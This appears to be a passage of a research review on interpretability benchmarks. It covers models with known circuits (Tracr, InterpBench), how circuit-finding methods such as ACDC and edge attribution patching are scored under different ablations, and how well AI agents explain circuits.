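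This is better evidence than the weights because it concerns how a model responds to the kind of method researchers want to test. But the average covers only five tasks, and the trained models in the comparison are tiny networks that each learned one of these tasks, so a model could resemble them and still be very different from a language model.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their ground-truth circuits may not be entirely accurate. In about half of the 16 main models, zero-ablating a component outside the circuit changed some answers. In the model that subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening ones, the median outside component changed 75% of them. However, they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

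The strictness loss may explain this. It requires an outside component to have the same effect whatever the input, but that effect can be a nonzero constant. Resample ablation leaves this constant in place, while zero ablation removes it.

Mean ablation can greatly reduce a model's accuracy when researchers apply it to all outside components at once. When answers within 0.05 of the original counted as correct, accuracy fell to 53% for the bracket model and 0% for the `frac_prevs` model. Even with a tolerance of 0.25, which is very generous for answers between 0 and 1, the `frac_prevs` model reached only 84%. The 14 models with categorical answers kept between 63% and 100% of their original answers.

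Gupta and colleagues point out that numerical answers are more sensitive to small changes, and that ablating many components together can push any model into unusual states. The training may also have contributed, since for these models it replaced only one component outside the circuit at a time. Whatever the cause, a faithfulness test with mean ablation would give the correct circuit for `frac_prevs` a score of zero.

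The models are also very small, and many are alike. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) counted 163 components in the circuits of 84 models, an average of 1.94 per circuit. Many of the programs only transform each number separately, for example by squaring or cubing it, which takes a single MLP. Tan and colleagues found that 48 of the 84 models have the same circuit as one of eight others. For a method that only has to locate the circuit, *InterpBench* is therefore a much smaller test than its total of 86 models suggests.

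SIIT doesn't always work either. Tan and colleagues tried to add models for 30 more *TracrBench* programs. One program took too long to compile, and 21 of the trained models failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left 8. They also excluded one of the original models because the released version was defective.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, reviewed the models public at the time and reported that some did not work as intended and others had only memorised their answers. They considered five models the most robust, but two of these, the `frac_prevs` and bracket models, did worst under mean ablation.

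### Several circuits in one model, and later approaches

Anders and Garriga-Alonso wanted models that do more than one task. They designed four circuits by hand, including one that checks whether parentheses balance and one that removes repeated tokens, and used SIIT to train several of them into the same transformer. An extra token at the start of each input indicates which task applies. The circuits share MLPs, and the researchers hoped this would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. They ran out of time to check whether such neurons had formed.

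Anders and Garriga-Alonso also changed SIIT itself, replacing each outside component with a probability of 50% so that training often disabled several together. If training replaced only one at a time, two spare heads could learn to do the same job, and each could compensate when the other was replaced. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for the 69 models they added to *InterpBench* after their main experiments.

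Anders and Garriga-Alonso planned to test sparse autoencoders on their models, but noticed that if an autoencoder doesn't find the expected features, the autoencoder may have failed or SIIT may not have produced the intended mechanism. A compiled model avoids this ambiguity because Tracr sets every weight.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides ground truth for features without using a transformer, by generating artificial activations from more than 16,000 known features in superposition. As in real models, some features are much more common than others, and many are correlated. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that in similar synthetic tests, the learned features explained 71% of the variance in the activations but matched only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the matched directions were nearly all for common features. Without known directions, researchers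 could have measured only the 71%. But synthetic activations of this kind do not come from a computation, so they cannot be used to test whether a method finds the right circuit.

Other researchers work with trained models. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) distils algorithms into pretrained language models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes training transformers from scratch while forcing most of their weights to be zero. This sparsity is one of the properties that make compiled models look unrealistic. The resulting circuits are simpler than those of ordinary models, but the models are extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Researchers also have to find the circuits after training, whereas the circuits of a compiled model are known in advance.

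Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit, or the only correct one, for an ordinary language model. Khan and colleagues therefore tested AI agents first on 84 *InterpBench* models, where the answers were known from the programs, and then on a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

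## What tests on models with known circuits have found

Conmy and colleagues tested their circuit-finding algorithm, ACDC, on two compiled models for which they knew every edge of the correct circuit. The results depended almost entirely on which ablation method they used.

### How ACDC works and how to score it

ACDC starts with the model's whole graph and deletes the edges that the task doesn't need. The user supplies inputs for the task, a second set of "corrupted" inputs and a threshold τ. ACDC then works back from the output, and at each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time:

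1. Replace what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted input.
2. Run the model and measure how far its output now is from the full model's output.
3. If this distance has grown by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.

With G for the full model, H for the current graph and H_new for the graph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge if

D(G, H_new) − D(G, H) < τ

For language models, D is the KL divergence between the two output distributions. The compiled models return lists of values, so Conmy and colleagues used the ordinary (L2) distance between lists instead. Deleted edges stay ablated for the rest of the run, so the order of deletion can matter, as it did in one of their experiments.

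ACDC keeps fewer edges as the threshold rises, so a fair score has to cover a range of thresholds. At each threshold, the researchers compute the share of the true circuit's edges that ACDC kept and the share of all other edges that it kept. Plotting the first share against the second gives a ROC curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for random guessing.

Conmy and colleagues joined the points of this curve pessimistically, so a score below 0.5 doesn't always mean a method did worse than chance. For example, a method that found 3 of 15 edges and no false ones at every threshold could score 0.2.

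### ACDC on two compiled programs

The two models were `frac_prevs` ("proportion" in the table below), whose circuit has 10 edges, and the list-reversal program, whose circuit has 15 edges. The corrupted version of each list was another list from the same dataset.

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods that they had adapted. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to switch off, with a penalty for each one left on. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters and keeps the top k. Both methods choose nodes, so an edge counts as found if the method keeps the nodes at both ends. The areas under the curve for edges were:

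| Method | Proportion, resample | Proportion, zero | Reversal, resample | Reversal, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.193 | 0.801 |

ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation. With resample ablation, it tied with HISP on the first program and did far worse on the second. The paper's main text says ACDC beat both rivals on the reversal program, but the table shows this only for zero ablation.

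Some of ACDC's lead also comes from counting edges, which puts methods that choose nodes at a disadvantage. When Conmy and colleagues scored nodes instead, Subnetwork Probing with zero ablation also got a perfect score on both programs. When they scored nodes under resampling, HISP beat ACDC on both, 0.909 to 0.750 and 0.750 to 0.312.

Conmy and colleagues don't explain why zeros work so well here, but the reason may be that an unused component in a Tracr model outputs exactly zero, so replacing its output with zero changes nothing. The used components carry values that the program needs. On the input x, a, c, x, the `frac_prevs` model should return 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. If ACDC zeroes the edge that carries `is_x` to the attention head, the model returns only zeros, at a distance of about 1.27 from the right answer. Deleting an unused edge adds a distance of 0, so even a tiny threshold separates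 used edges like this one from unused ones.

Resampling, by contrast, can only detect information that differs between the two inputs. Positions are the same in every list, so Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position embeddings in the corrupted inputs. Otherwise, ACDC missed every component that depends only on position. The reversal program probably has the same problem with `length`. If all the test lists are equally long, the components that compute the length give the same output on every list, and ACDC deletes them. This would help explain the very low score of 0.200.

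Zero ablation did not do as well on trained models. On the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, ACDC scored 0.539 with zeros and 0.869 with resampling. The scores were 0.701 and 0.853 on a circuit for comparing years, and 0.906 and 0.982 on one for completing Python documentation. Choosing the type of ablation from results on compiled models would therefore have led to lower scores on all three circuits.

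Conmy and colleagues also built a tiny transformer by hand in which either of two attention heads is enough to produce the output. ACDC found only one of the heads. Removing the first didn't change the output, so ACDC discarded it and then had to keep the other. Subnetwork Probing also found one head, along with several unnecessary nodes, and HISP found neither. The two compiled programs have no such backup heads, so ACDC could get perfect scores on them despite this weakness.

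Conmy and colleagues also tested methods on a model with no circuit to find. They made it by shuffling the weights of a small trained model so that it could no longer do its task. With zero ablation, HISP and Subnetwork Probing could still find subgraphs that moved the shuffled model's output towards the original's. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

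### Other methods on compiled models

Several later methods got perfect results on compiled models. The method in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), which learns a mask over edges by gradient descent, recovered the same two circuits exactly. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), a pruning method found every neuron in the circuits of four compiled programs that copy, repeat, reverse or swap parts of a string.

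*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports an area of 1.0 on four programs, including sorting. For this test, an attention component counted as part of the circuit if it wrote anything substantial to the residual stream. Such components are easy to identify in a compiled model because the unused ones write nothing. So many scores are perfect that we can't tell from these small programs which method is best.

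Compiled models have also served as training data. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a transformer to translate compiled weights back into RASP. They generated random programs of 5 to 12 lines, discarded those that Tracr couldn't compile properly or quickly, and kept about 533,000 pairs of programs and weights, far more than anyone could collect by finding circuits by hand. Their decompiler reads each weight matrix as one token and writes the program piece by piece.

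On 1,000 new programs, 91% of the decompiler's outputs compiled, 73% computed the same function as the original program, and 26% were identical to it. Some differences were harmless. For instance, one output used the absolute value of a number where the original replaced negative numbers with zero, but the number was a count, so it could never be negative.

Two programs can compute the same function by different methods, so the share of correctly recovered mechanisms is between 26% and 73%. Some of the new programs may also not have been new problems, because in a sample of 10,000 programs from the dataset, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program.

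Thurnherr and Riesen report no tests on trained models and expect serious obstacles. Their decompiler was trained only on sparse compiled weights, and it has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the models it decompiles, which would make it impractical for large language models. Even a correct 12-line RASP program can take a person several minutes to understand. They suggest training the decompiler on Tracr's compressed models as a next step.

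### Five methods on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-finding methods on the 16 main semi-synthetic models in *InterpBench*: ACDC, node and edge versions of Subnetwork Probing, and two forms of edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP avoids ACDC's many runs by estimating the effect of all edges at once. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the activations on two inputs by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change. EAP with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs (ten in this comparison).

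Gupta and colleagues scored each method by the area under its ROC curve for edges and compared the scores statistically. The effect size below is the probability that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's, so 0.5 means no difference:

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Subnetwork Probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
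| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |

ACDC clearly did better than plain EAP and node-level Subnetwork Probing. Earlier tests by Conmy and colleagues had not settled whether ACDC was better than Subnetwork Probing.

The order of the top three methods is less certain. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is significantly better than edge-level Subnetwork Probing but that EAP with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC. The effect sizes don't support this distinction, because ACDC's advantage over edge-level Subnetwork Probing is smaller than its advantage over EAP with integrated gradients. The p-value of 0.028 for the first comparison is also weak evidence, since it is one of ten pairwise comparisons. The p-value of 0.099 for the second, on 16 models, means only that the test found no clear difference. On one model, which checks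 whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC.

Gupta and colleagues suspect that the very small gradients in these models worsened the results of Subnetwork Probing and plain EAP, but not ACDC, which doesn't use gradients. EAP with integrated gradients still did well, perhaps because it also measures gradients at points between the two inputs, where they are larger. Plain EAP's last place is therefore weak evidence about how it would do on a language model.

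The semi-synthetic models were somewhat harder than compiled ones. On all but five tasks, ACDC found edges at least as well in the compiled model as in the semi-synthetic one. But the semi-synthetic models are still much easier than GPT-2 small. In 11 of the 16, replacing any single component of the circuit changed the answer practically every time. When Gupta and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small the same way, replacing a component inside the circuit had an average effect of only 2.8%, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it, and some outside components had a larger effect than some inside ones.

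### Choosing between two circuits

An algorithm may produce several candidate circuits, and researchers usually choose the one with the highest faithfulness score. They do so even though Geng and colleagues' tests on language models showed how often the worse of two circuits scores higher. In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed statistical tests that also examine whether a circuit is minimal.

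They ran the same test on ten *InterpBench* models. For pairs of circuits from four search algorithms, faithfulness favoured the one that agreed less often with the full model at these rates:

| Ablation used for the faithfulness score | *InterpBench* | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Mean | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zero | 28.9% | 41.2% |

Under resampling, most of the *InterpBench* errors were minor. The preferred circuit agreed with the model only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points less often than the better one, depending on the algorithm.

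The errors were much larger when Geng and colleagues replaced some of the known circuit's edges with others. In the model that swaps neighbouring elements of a list, zero ablation gave the altered circuit a higher score than the known one in 71.7% of comparisons, against 1.1% under resampling and none under mean ablation. In the cases where zero ablation favoured the altered circuit, that circuit agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often than the known one. So zero ablation, which gave ACDC perfect results on compiled models, was the least reliable choice on semi-synthetic ones, probably because it removes the constant outputs that SIIT allows outside the circuit.

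A circuit can agree with the full model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. On nine of the ten tasks, the circuits that EAP with integrated gradients found agreed with the full model more often, on average, than the known circuit did. On the tenth, both agreed with the model every time.

This may be because of how Geng and colleagues converted the known circuits into sets of edges. *InterpBench* specifies which nodes belong to a circuit, so they kept every outgoing edge of each of these nodes. In one model, this turned 30 listed edges into 587. Many of the added edges probably carry nothing useful, and an algorithm allowed the same number of edges can include more useful ones in place of some of them.

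The way researchers compare circuits can change the result even when the true circuits are unknown. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs and compared the circuits of different versions. The circuits seemed to share most of their attention heads, but this overlap fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low from the start, sometimes close to chance.

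Geng and colleagues suspect that faithfulness misranks circuits because ablation changes the circuits' inputs. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had clearly misranked and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, including 47 of the 50 from *InterpBench*, they found a set of signals whose restoration led faithfulness to rank the better circuit higher, and this also held on new inputs. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, so the experiment shows that the replaced signals can determine the ranking, but not how often they do.

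### AI agents that explain circuits

The methods so far find a circuit but don't explain what its parts do. Khan and colleagues tested whether AI agents could explain them. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, gives an agent one of 84 *InterpBench* models, its known circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs. The agent has to describe each component, assign it one of five roles and work out the overall task. In `frac_prevs`, for example, the MLP that detects "x" is an "indicator" and the head that averages is an "aggregator".

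Their agent, HyVE, examines a component, forms a hypothesis about it and writes code for an experiment to test the hypothesis. If the result refutes the hypothesis, it tries again, up to three times. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct roles | 79% | 76% | 74% | 67% |
| Description quality (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
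| Correct tasks | 75% | 83% | 63% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 93% | 80% | 52% | 62% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look. The benchmark has 120 MLPs and 43 attention components. The counts for three of the five roles add up to 120 and those for the other two add up to 43, so each role seems to apply to only one type of component. If so, an agent that called every MLP a "mapper" and every attention component an "aggregator" would get 104 of 163 right (64%) without running any experiments, only slightly fewer than Qwen3-Coder.

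An agent can also guess the task from the examples alone. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified as many tasks as HyVE did with the same language model, but intervened on the model's components in only 15 cases. In four cases, it never loaded the model. A good description is harder to guess, and no agent scored above 0.59 on description quality.

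Most failures came when the agents tested their hypotheses. On a sample of 17 components, the hypotheses of the three strongest models almost always fitted the models' observations. But some planned experiments did not test the whole hypothesis, and others failed because of programming errors. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the most reliable code but planned weaker experiments. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro got right fell from 83% to 69%.

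The ranking changed on Llama-3-8B's circuit for adding three numbers. Human judges rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions as correct for eight of the ten components and GPT-5.4's for six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the semi-synthetic models, got only one right. It often assumed that a component caused the answer because its output correlated with the answer. The Llama circuit includes components whose outputs correlate with the answer but that have little effect on it when researchers intervene on them.
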